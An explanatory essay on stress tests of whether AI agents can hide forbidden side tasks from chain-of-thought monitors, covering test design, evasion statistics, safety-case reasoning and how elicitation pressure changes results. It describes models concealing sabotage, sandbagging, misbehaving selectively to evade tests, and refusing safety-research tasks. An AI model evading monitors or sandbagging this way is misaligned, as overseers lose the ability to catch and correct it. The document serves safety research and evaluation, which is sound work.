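# What tests of chain-of-thought evasion can tell us about future AI models

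## What an evasion stress test measures

An evasion stress test is an experiment on two AI systems, an agent and a monitor. Testers give the agent an ordinary task and a forbidden one. The monitor reads the agent's work and tries to tell whether anything is wrong. The score is how often the agent does the forbidden task without being caught. AI developers and outside institutes run these tests because agents now browse the web, write and run code and work alongside other agents, and developers cannot yet guarantee that they will always behave as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make both points in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

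Much of this work concerns the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Through early 2026, models were mostly bad at hiding misbehaviour from a monitor that could read that text. Researchers disagree about what this implies for stronger models, and part of the disagreement is about what the tests count.

### Reasoning models and their monitors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the early 2020s, researchers found that models solve harder problems when asked to think out loud first. The resulting text is called a chain of thought (CoT). *What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025) compares it to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they act or answer.

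That training makes the text interesting to an overseer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that when an ordinary model thinks out loud on request, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Reasoning models learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good final results. If the reward depends only on the result, training shapes the CoT only by favouring reasoning that helps produce good results. The CoT can therefore contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as a plan to cheat. It is lucky that overseers can read this reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that a decade ago researchers expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers, which would have left overseers with only behaviour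 to examine.

A monitor is a system that reviews what an agent does and flags anything suspicious. It is usually another AI model, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When the monitor flags an action, the developer can block it, substitute a safer one or have someone look more closely.

Monitors differ in what information they receive. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scheme that OpenAI used on its model GPT-6 Astra. A CoT-only monitor receives the inputs and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor receives the inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results, but not the reasoning. A full-context monitor receives all of these. Running all three on the same agent shows how much the reasoning reveals beyond what the actions reveal.

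Monitors in real use are part of larger systems. In October 2026 OpenAI described one with four layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Classifiers that need little compute first screen the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and if it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. A stress test of a single monitor covers roughly the middle of that system.

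Evasion stress tests concern monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which one can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This broad definition covers honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and strategies, and it does not require the system to be hiding anything. The primer also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Taylor and colleagues define monitorability more narrowly, as how reliably overseers can catch an agent that misbehaves, which is closer to what a stress test can score.

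### One test, step by step

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) is a simple example of the design. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

The agent receives one of six main tasks, which would take a skilled person between two minutes and several hours, and one of nine side tasks, most of them short. Some side tasks are harmless, such as counting the items in a list, while others are harmful, such as installing a software package with a known security hole. The agent must finish the side task without alerting the monitor. METR treats this as a proxy for sabotage and for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Even the harmless side tasks are useful for this purpose, because the monitor has no reason to expect them.

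The monitor then receives the main task, a transcript of the run and an instruction to look for work that does not belong to the task. It does not receive the side-task instruction, because it would then only have to check for one known act, and a real overseer would not know in advance which act to look for. The monitor returns its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the agent did work outside the main task.

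Testers need a threshold to turn that number into a verdict. METR also ran the agents on main tasks alone, and for each pairing of agent and monitor it set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of these innocent runs. A lower threshold would catch more misbehaviour but raise more false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. The threshold is also noisy, because with 120 innocent runs, about six determine where it falls. For the worst pairings, METR's confidence intervals were about 50 percentage points wide.

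What remains is to count, and the choice of denominator matters more than one might expect. *Monitor recall* is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The *evasion rate* is the share of runs in which the agent misbehaves and the monitor does not flag it, and one can take that share over all runs or only over those in which the agent completed the side task. Here are two invented models, each with 100 runs that included a side task:

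| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or failed the side task | 10 | 80 |
| Completed it, monitor flagged the run | 81 | 11 |
| Completed it, monitor did not flag the run | 9 | 9 |
| Monitor recall | 81 of 90 = 90% | 11 of 20 = 55% |
| Evasion rate, all runs | 9 of 100 = 9% | 9 of 100 = 9% |
| Evasion rate, completed side tasks only | 9 of 90 = 10% | 9 of 20 = 45% |

Over all runs, the two models score the same. But Model B evades the monitor in almost half of the runs where it does the forbidden thing, and its overall score is low only because it usually refuses or fails. The bottom row is therefore more relevant to what happens once a successor stops refusing. Refusals and failures occur in real tests too. Among METR's agents, OpenAI's o3-pro often refused certain side tasks, while GPT-5 failed side tasks in 9% of runs, so METR reports the results both ways.

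METR mainly compared how often monitors caught the side task with and without access to the model's reasoning. In runs where GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time when its reasoning was hidden and 80% of the time when they could read it. (These are METR's corrected figures, from July 2026; the summary at the top of its page still gives a gain of over 50 points.) For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, though METR had just a summary of that model's reasoning. These percentages are averages over monitors of differing strength, so they do not show how often the best available monitor would catch the side task.

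METR also compared the agents' and monitors' *time horizons*, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. When the reasoning was hidden, agents evaded detection more often the further their time horizon exceeded the monitor's. An evasion rate therefore applies only to a particular agent and monitor at a particular threshold for flagging, and a stronger monitor can lower it without any change in the agent. Some of the misses had little to do with the agent's skill at evasion. Monitors fairly often described the odd behaviour but rated it as not suspicious enough to flag.

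Another reason for caution about the agents' side of the score is that METR had done little *elicitation*, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. It had not pushed the agents to conceal their reasoning or optimised them for the double task, and only a small minority of runs contained any interesting strategy for hiding. METR thinks better elicitation might improve the agents' performance substantially.

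### Why the reasoning gives a model away

Tests like this would have little point if models could think without writing their thoughts down. In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues explain why, for now, models often cannot. The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and AISI, and much of the later work builds on it.

Part of Korbak and colleagues' argument rests on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Each time a transformer produces a token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges high in the stack can reach a lower layer only if the model writes a token, which it then reads in at the bottom. The depth of the stack therefore limits how many reasoning steps the model can carry out in sequence without writing, and a problem that needs more steps forces it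 to use the CoT as working memory. They call this the externalised reasoning property, and add that by default humans can understand what the model writes.

The words "by default" matter there because nothing in the architecture guarantees that a token means what it seems to mean. Models write *legible* reasoning, which a reader can easily follow, because they first learned language from human text.

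If the most serious harms need long reasoning, a monitor will have written reasoning to read in the cases that matter most. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. They acknowledge that some dangerous acts need little thought, and that these will become more common as people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work. They also note that even on a hard task, the written reasoning could look innocent while the incriminating reasoning stays in the model's internal activity. As models manage more complex reasoning without writing, fewer tasks will force them to write. Researchers can track this with a *no-CoT time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human would need for problems that the model solves half the time without written reasoning.

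The rest of the argument depends on models' tendency to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have repeatedly found models stating outright in the CoT that they intend to cheat, and a monitor can catch such statements. But models may not always write their reasoning down, so when a task does not require it, a CoT with no signs of misbehavior is weak evidence that the model is safe.

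Korbak and colleagues admit they do not know how much of the monitorability seen so far exists because models need to write out their reasoning, and how much because they do so out of habit. This is a central question for forecasting the next model. The need comes from a limit set by architecture, which should give way gradually as models improve, and testers can measure how far it has moved, but a habit could disappear with one change in training.

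That is largely why the paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "fragile". More reinforcement learning on results alone might let the CoT drift away from readable English. Developers might reward or penalise the CoT itself, to make it shorter or more polite, and so teach models to write reasoning that no longer reflects how they decide. Training pressure on the final answers could also affect the CoT, since the same network writes both. New architectures might let models reason at length internally without writing anything. The forum post announcing *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the method as a medium-term safety gain that might not scale to superintelligence. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, likewise warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity.

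### Ability, propensity and plain omission

Two distinctions are easy to lose when a test produces a single percentage.

One distinction is between ability and propensity. Ability is whether a model can evade when it tries, and propensity is how likely it is to try without being told to. (Korbak and colleagues also use the phrase "propensity to think out loud", but that refers to the habit described above.) A test that instructs the agent to hide a side task measures ability, as far as the testers can elicit it, and reveals very little about whether the model would do this uninstructed. Watching a model that has no such instruction gives evidence about propensity, but if it never misbehaves, testers don't learn how well it can hide misbehavior.

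Propensity is also hard to measure because testers cannot put a model in every situation it will meet. For this reason, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes all such evaluations as proxies. It singles out *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness can bias results in either direction. Models may behave better when they are observed, but in one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases.

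The other distinction is between evading a monitor and giving an incomplete account. Every chain of thought leaves something out. Researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it omits a factor that influenced the model's answer, and they have shown many times that this happens. But a poor faithfulness score does not measure evasion, because the omissions may not matter to an overseer. A chain of thought may skip half the steps behind a decision and still contain the sentence that reveals the plan. This is why Korbak and colleagues hold that monitoring can be worthwhile without complete transcripts of thought. They also note that tests of faithfulness mostly use simple question-answering and cannot separate reasoning a model had to write out from reasoning it merely happened to write.

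Deliberate evasion is harder for a model than leaving something out by accident. The model has to do the forbidden work while keeping signs of it out of the text, or write misleading text, and on a hard task it has to do this while still using the CoT to think. A related measure is *CoT controllability*, how often a model follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning while still working on the problem. The evasion rate counts an unflagged run the same way whether the model concealed something, the model left it out by accident, or the monitor missed signs in the text.

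Developers have reasons to want the scores to mean more than this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. They also conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at controlling its own CoT. A safety case for a model still in training has to rely at least partly on tests of existing models, so developers need to know what it implies about future models if existing ones rarely evade their monitors.

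## What a low evasion rate allows one to infer

Suppose a developer runs an evasion test 300 times and the model never gets a side task past the monitor. The developer would like to conclude that the next model won't manage it either. That conclusion takes four inferences, each with its own assumptions:

1. From the observed rate to the true rate on the same test. The testers need enough runs, and the outcome of one run must not depend on another.
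2. From the true rate to the model's best ability. The testers must have pushed the model hard enough, and the model must have tried.
3. From its best ability to its conduct in use. The model must not gain anything in use that it lacked in the test, such as better tools or a weaker monitor. If it is able to evade, one also has to know when it would.
4. From this model to the next. Whatever kept the score low must survive further training.

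### Zero evasions in 300 runs

If a model evades the monitor with probability *p* in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no evasion in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 runs, this chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so a true rate above about 1% would produce no evasions less than one time in twenty. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, their absence does not mean the drug is free of them.

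*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Ruling out a 1% rate to this standard takes 299 trials without harmful behaviour, a 0.1% rate about 3,000, and a 0.01% rate about 30,000.

A bound of 1% sounds low, but an agent in use may get many attempts. With a 1% chance each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives the highest risk that a clean test leaves open, if attempts in use are just like the test runs:

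| Clean independent runs | Upper bound per attempt | Over 100 attempts | Over 1,000 attempts | Over 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

These figures are upper bounds, and the 300 runs are also consistent with a true rate of zero. To bring the upper bound down to 5% for the chance of any evasion across all attempts, testers need about 58 runs without evasion for every attempt the model will have.

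The calculation also assumes that the model can keep trying after it fails. If the monitor flags every failure and the developer withdraws the model at the first flag, the model never gets 100 attempts and the 63% drops to 1%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the consequences of failure matter for harmful tasks with several stages. With four stages, a 1% chance of success at each attempt, and 100 attempts in all, an agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing if every failure sends it back to the start, but almost a 2% chance if it keeps the stages it has passed. A monitor that only blocks flagged actions may leave the agent's earlier progress intact, so the response to a flag can matter as much as the rate of flagging.

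Real test runs are rarely independent. Testers often write a few tasks and run each one many times, and a model that fails to hide its work on a task once will probably fail again. Kaur gives a standard correction: divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation between runs within a group. If the 300 runs consist of 12 tasks with 25 runs each, a correlation of just 0.1 makes them worth about 88 independent runs. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%, and the ceiling over 100 attempts from 63% to about 97%. (Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but the direction is not in doubt.)

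Attempts in deployment can also depend on one another. Suppose one hidden fact, such as whether the monitor has a certain blind spot, decides every attempt in a deployment. The chance of at least one evasion in 100 attempts then falls back to 1%, but in that 1% of deployments the monitor misses all 100. This dependence can be worse than independence when a harmful task has several stages. In a two-stage example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a 1% chance of passing each stage gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of passing both at the first try if the stages are independent, but a 1-in-100 chance if the same hidden fact decides both.

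Published results often lack the numbers needed for these inferences. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. The rule of three does not apply directly to any of these counts, and a 0% reported without a denominator may not be exactly zero. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful events and trials. None of the nine documents gave the correlation between trials.

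Refusals also reduce the sample size. If the model refused the side task in 240 of the 300 runs, only the other 60 test how well it hides, and the upper bound is 5%.

### Whether the test would have exposed an able model

Even if a model never evades in a million runs with the same prompt, testers learn only how it performs with that prompt. To infer that the model is unable to evade, they need some reason to think that a model with that ability would have evaded more often in their test.

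Kaur quantifies this by comparing how often a testing procedure draws out the harmful behaviour from a dangerous model with how often it does so from an acceptable one. Suppose the rates are 90% and 10%. If the procedure then draws out nothing, that result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one, so a single attempt gives good evidence that the model is acceptable. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the ratio is only 1.5, and five independent attempts that draw out nothing are weaker evidence than one such attempt with the first procedure.

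A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts and adjusts each one to the last response. Estimating the 90% requires a reference model that testers know has the ability, for instance because they trained it to evade. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests expose them. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a clean result means that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to detect it. METR could not draw the stronger conclusion from its results because it had done little to bring out its agents' best performance. The comparison would also fail if a model deliberately underperformed.

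### Arguing that the model cannot

If a model cannot do a harmful thing even when testers push it to, its intentions don't matter. This is an *inability argument*. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes it from three other arguments with the example of a robber and a diamond. One might argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service has vouched for its safety (deference). An evasion test mostly supports a control argument, but the reasoning has the same form as an inability argument, because it relies on the jailed robber being unable to pick the lock.

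Developers have leaned on inability because it is the easiest of these arguments to make. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, used it when they sketched an early safety case for a widely available system, claiming that the system was too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show why it is attractive. By scheming they mean the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

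P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

If the first factor is close to zero, the product is too, so nobody has to estimate the second factor. This helps because Balesni and colleagues think that arguments about whether a model's goals are good are too immature to support a safety case.

Together, the two papers by Clymer and Balesni and their colleagues ask a developer to defend at least these premises:

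- The developer has identified all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks stand in for them well enough that a model which fails the tasks would fail at the real thing.
- The testers have brought out close to the best the model can do, including by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of success.
- The model stays incapable for as long as people use it, even as it learns and as they modify it or give it better tools.

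A low evasion rate is mainly evidence of how the model performs on the chosen tasks, and weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged that the evidence moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the company's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

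They also questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks, without anyone having to outwit an overseer. A model with such access might do great damage before anyone could act on a flag.

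An inability argument expires when its premise about duration stops holding. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from capability tests as practical and able to provide strong evidence, but weak in *scalability*, meaning how far they extend to more capable systems. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the abilities that the argument depends on it lacking. The reviewers of the DeepMind case add that developers are working to increase many of those abilities because they also make a product more useful. The reviewers also want a safety case to explain how long it holds and what observation would end it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists growth in capability during the period of the claim as one of three challenges about timing.

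A developer can gain some time with a *margin of safety*. In Clymer and colleagues' proposal, testers also give the model easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions is further from danger than one that fails only the hardest. Both score zero on the hardest version, so that score alone doesn't show how much a model would have to improve to score above zero.

### If the model could evade

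Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to evade monitoring, it has to predict whether the model will do so in use. The evasion rate in tests helps with that prediction only if the tests resemble real use in the ways that affect whether the model evades.

Kaur shows that a clean test alone sets no upper limit on harm in use. If a model misbehaves only in one kind of situation, which almost never occurs in the test but is common in use, the test can come out clean however many runs it has, while the rate of harm in use is close to 100%. A limit requires an assumption linking the test to use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the assumption their calculations need, which the test does not check. At every point in use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of success must be no higher than the test measured.

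The gap is a particular problem for deliberate misbehaviour, because the model may influence when it happens. Balesni and colleagues describe a "rare failure" strategy in which a model misbehaves at only one in 10,000 good opportunities. The model doesn't need to be able to tell tests from real use to do this. A test of 300 runs would have about a 3% chance of catching it, but over 10,000 real opportunities it would have a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once.

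Tests that don't instruct a model to misbehave give more direct evidence about its conduct, but a finding of no misbehavior needs the same careful interpretation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part. Refusing is not sabotage, but it leaves open what the models would have done if they had accepted the work.

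For some rare behaviours, testers can learn more than that none occurred in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of just recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could use small tests to forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry across up to 1,000 times as many queries. This is progress on the problem of scale, but it does not obviously help with a model that misbehaves selectively, because the forecast extends a pattern from the queries tested to many more of a similar kind.

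### The necessity argument

None of this is a reason to expect the next model to score low too. The best candidate for such a reason is Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, which says that if a task is hard enough, a model has to reason in text that a monitor can read, regardless of the model's tendencies.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns this into a two-part safety case. The developer first shows that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning (an inability argument). The developer then shows that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made the catastrophe possible. Any route to catastrophe that involves no readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

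This makes the argument testable and shows when it stops applying. Suppose a model's no-CoT time horizon is three minutes, and planning a particular act of sabotage would take a person twenty. The argument applies to that sabotage, but it would no longer apply if a successor's horizon were thirty minutes, even with the same monitor and a model no more inclined to misbehave. Researchers have begun to measure how fast these horizons grow.

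Even when a task requires a chain of thought (CoT), the part the monitor is looking for may not. A long coding job may take pages of reasoning while the decision to do it badly takes almost none. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities into levels. At the lowest level, the model may not need the CoT at all. At the next, it needs the CoT to reach its answer. Above that, it needs the CoT to process the factor the monitor is looking for. At the highest level, it must spend many consecutive steps mainly on that factor.

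The researchers tested the middle levels on harmless problems. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions based on a patient's details. They removed one detail at a time and sampled the model's answers at least a thousand times with and without it. For example, if including a detail raises the rate of correct answers from 40% to 50%, it must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers given with it. They counted the CoT as necessary only where the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately.

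On those cases the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never presented either as a reason. To test whether the details affected the answer only after the reasoning was written, the researchers inserted each one at the point where the answer had settled, keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% and 14% of the full effects, so most of the influence had come through the reasoning that the model needed to write.

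The result undercuts the simple version of the argument, in which any reasoning a model needs to do will be revealing. But it doesn't measure evasion, because these models had at most 31 billion parameters and nothing to hide. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work at their top level, if the model has to reason about the monitored factor for long enough, it isn't skilled at controlling its CoT, and training hasn't pushed it to hide its reasoning. They did not test this. A planned act of sabotage might well belong at that level, but a slight bias in a research summary probably would not.

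### How much reassurance is left

The best case for cautious reassurance is limited to the claim that the present model, under a good monitor, seldom hides harmful work that requires long reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this claim with a broad set of tests, in which leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Reading the CoT worked better than watching actions alone, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Many of the worst plans would also require repeated success, and a developer that investigates every flag does not let a model fail many times without consequence.

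Clean results also have some statistical value. By Kaur's formula, 520 independent clean trials favour a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 14 to 1. If testers have also tried hard to elicit evasion and found a wide margin of safety, they can reasonably conclude that this kind of evasion is unlikely to be common in the present model, and rely on that conclusion for a limited period.

A low average evasion rate across situations that testers chose may not capture the risk. Korbak and colleagues note that most of the danger might lie in situations where a human attacker or the model itself is trying to get past the monitor. A model may score low because it is unable to evade, because testers prompted it badly, or because it is waiting for a better opportunity. The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, which lead to very different expectations about a successor.

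The assumptions can also fail together. A more capable model may need less written reasoning, have more control over what it does write, and judge better when an opportunity is worth taking. One round of training could weaken all three assumptions, so a developer cannot multiply their separate chances of failure to show that a joint failure is very unlikely. There are already signs of such changes. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI's tests of CoT controllability found that the rate on chains of moderate length rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

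For the next model, the sceptical case is stronger than the case for reassurance, which depends on a margin of safety and on the model's need to write out its reasoning. Both have to be measured again after training. Older measurements can still help if they show how much a successor would have to improve before a low evasion rate stopped being informative, which the rate alone doesn't show, even when it is zero.

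## Tests that instruct models to evade, and how hard they push

The natural way to test whether a model can evade its monitor is to tell it to, because this works even if the model has no inclination to misbehave. But a model can also score low on evasion because the testers gave it poor instructions. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a monitor OpenAI had once used in production missed at most 0.5% of standard attacks but up to 23% of better-prepared ones on the same tasks.

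A developer that had run only the standard attacks would have reported a miss rate at least 46 times lower with the same monitor and tasks. A low miss rate from a test that instructs a model to evade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hard the testers tried to get it past the monitor.

### What counts as pushing hard enough

Elicitation is adequate for a given claim when more of it would not overturn the claim. Nobody can show this directly, because it concerns methods that the testers have not tried. Griffin and colleagues, who work with AISI, write that a developer would have to argue that no stronger optimisation was available and that no untried way of preparing attacks would have behaved differently. Their own search shows how easy it is to be wrong about this. They found nothing for several weeks, then found three separate ways past the monitor. If they had run out of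 time during those weeks, they would have had a low miss rate and a seemingly good reason to trust it.

What testers can do is change one setting at a time and see whether the rate moves.

The prompt is the easiest part of a test to change. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) gave models simple pairs of tasks, one open and one hidden, and increased the pressure to conceal the hidden one in steps. Under no pressure, or only one kind, models that completed both tasks evaded the monitor less than 1% of the time. The most effective combinations raised this to about 25% on average, and to between 75% and 90% for Claude models that reasoned in their visible answers. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open models stayed near zero at every level of pressure. A tester who used only a mild prompt would have recorded near-zero rates for all the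 models, and could not have identified the ones that evade under stronger pressure.

Testers can also provide *guidance*, meaning step-by-step instructions for the side task. Guidance can raise the evasion rate by helping a model that could not have worked out what to do. It may also raise the rate for a reason unrelated to the model's competence, by leaving the monitor less evidence. A model that is given a plan does not need to write one in its chain of thought, and testers remove the instructions before the monitor reads the transcript.

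Prompts and guidance can only draw out abilities that a model already has. METR points out that developers don't train current models to work on a main task and a secret one at the same time, and that there is no strong reason to expect ordinary training to teach this. Further training can teach it. When Griffin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to prepare attacks, the monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5%, the same as with the standard prompts, to 20.8%, depending on how far they took the optimisation.

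An evasion rate measured after such training is harder to interpret. The model in use has not had the training, so the rate probably overstates how often that model could evade now. It is closer to what a successor might manage if ordinary training happened to build the same skill. A rate that stays low after serious training is therefore much better evidence that models struggle to evade than a low rate after a prompt, even though the trained model is less realistic.

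A larger reasoning budget can make evasion harder, because every extra sentence of reasoning is another chance for the model to give itself away. *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, even without any instruction to hide. On other tasks, models generally do better with more computation, and AISI has found higher success rates with larger budgets in tests of hacking. A tester who runs a model only at its highest setting to make the test as hard as possible may therefore measure the lowest evasion rate the model can produce. Tests need to cover the whole range of budgets, including those that allow very little reasoning.

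More attempts also raise the evasion rate, or at least the highest rate that testers see, but some of that rise is due to chance. Suppose testers try 20 prompts, each with a true evasion rate of 5%, and run each prompt 50 times. Slightly more than half the time, at least one prompt will show a rate of 12% or more by luck alone. Zolkowski and colleagues tried 38 settings and reported averages over the five best for each model, so chance may have raised their figures slightly. For safety purposes, this error is on the cautious side, and testers can correct it by rerunning the prompt with the highest rate on fresh tasks. Stopping the search too early is more dangerous. OpenAI now uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, alongside fixed sets of test tasks, and this should make long searches cheaper.

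The last setting is the choice of monitor. In August 2025, METR ran an evasion test that scored each monitor by the chance that it would rate a random disguised run as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. The small model GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.82, and the stronger o3 averaged 0.94. In METR's later tests with side tasks, GPT-5 as a monitor caught nearly every run in which an agent completed one of the longer, more conspicuous side tasks. It did worse when the agent could do most of the work in reasoning that the monitor could not see.

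Monitors also differ in how many false alarms their owners will tolerate. METR set its thresholds to flag about 5% of innocent runs, while Zolkowski and colleagues allowed at most 1%. For a company with 100,000 innocent runs a day, that would mean about 5,000 false alarms under METR's thresholds and at most 1,000 under the stricter limit. The stricter limit makes a monitor easier to evade, so the two groups' evasion rates are not directly comparable. If a developer wants to use a test's evasion rate as an upper limit on risk, the test monitor should be no stronger than the one in use and should flag no larger a share of innocent runs.

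### Why the results of 2025 could differ so much

Three results from 2025 seem to contradict one another. METR repeated part of a Google DeepMind study with other models and found that those models could not evade even weaker monitors without losing a lot of accuracy. Zolkowski and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 3.7 under strong pressure to conceal a harmful side task, and the detection rate fell from about 96% to about 10%. In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, Anthropic trained the same Claude model against two monitors at once, one for its reasoning and one for its output, but this did not produce hidden reasoning that helped with the harmful task.

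All three can be right, because the researchers asked for different things.

METR's models had to answer a hard science question while disguising which science the reasoning was about. METR used 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with written reasoning than without. At every step, the model needed the content it had to disguise. Zolkowski and colleagues also chose side tasks on which reasoning helped, but there the model mostly had to keep its purpose out of the text. An agent that makes a payment has to reason about accounts and amounts whether or not anyone authorised the payment. Bürger and colleagues describe this difference between needing a chain of thought and having to reason at length about what the monitor is meant to detect.

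The monitors also had access to different information. The fall to 10% was for monitors that read only the chain of thought. Anthropic's model likewise learned to evade a reasoning monitor or an output monitor when it faced only one of them, but it could not evade the combination while still benefiting from its reasoning. More information does not always help a monitor, though. Before Zolkowski and colleagues applied any pressure, GPT-4o mini reading only the reasoning caught about 96% of successful side tasks, more than the much stronger GPT-5 caught with the full transcript. An overseer would have had good reason to prefer the CoT-only monitor until the model began to hide its reasoning.

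The results also depend on the choice of model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the CoT monitor still caught 86% to 88% of successful side tasks under the same pressure that had let Sonnet 3.7 evade it. Sonnet 4 may have been less able to control its reasoning, or the prompts may have suited it less well, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. METR's replication has the same problem, since it borrowed instructions that the original researchers had tuned on a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zolkowski and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might produce stronger concealment than their prompts did.

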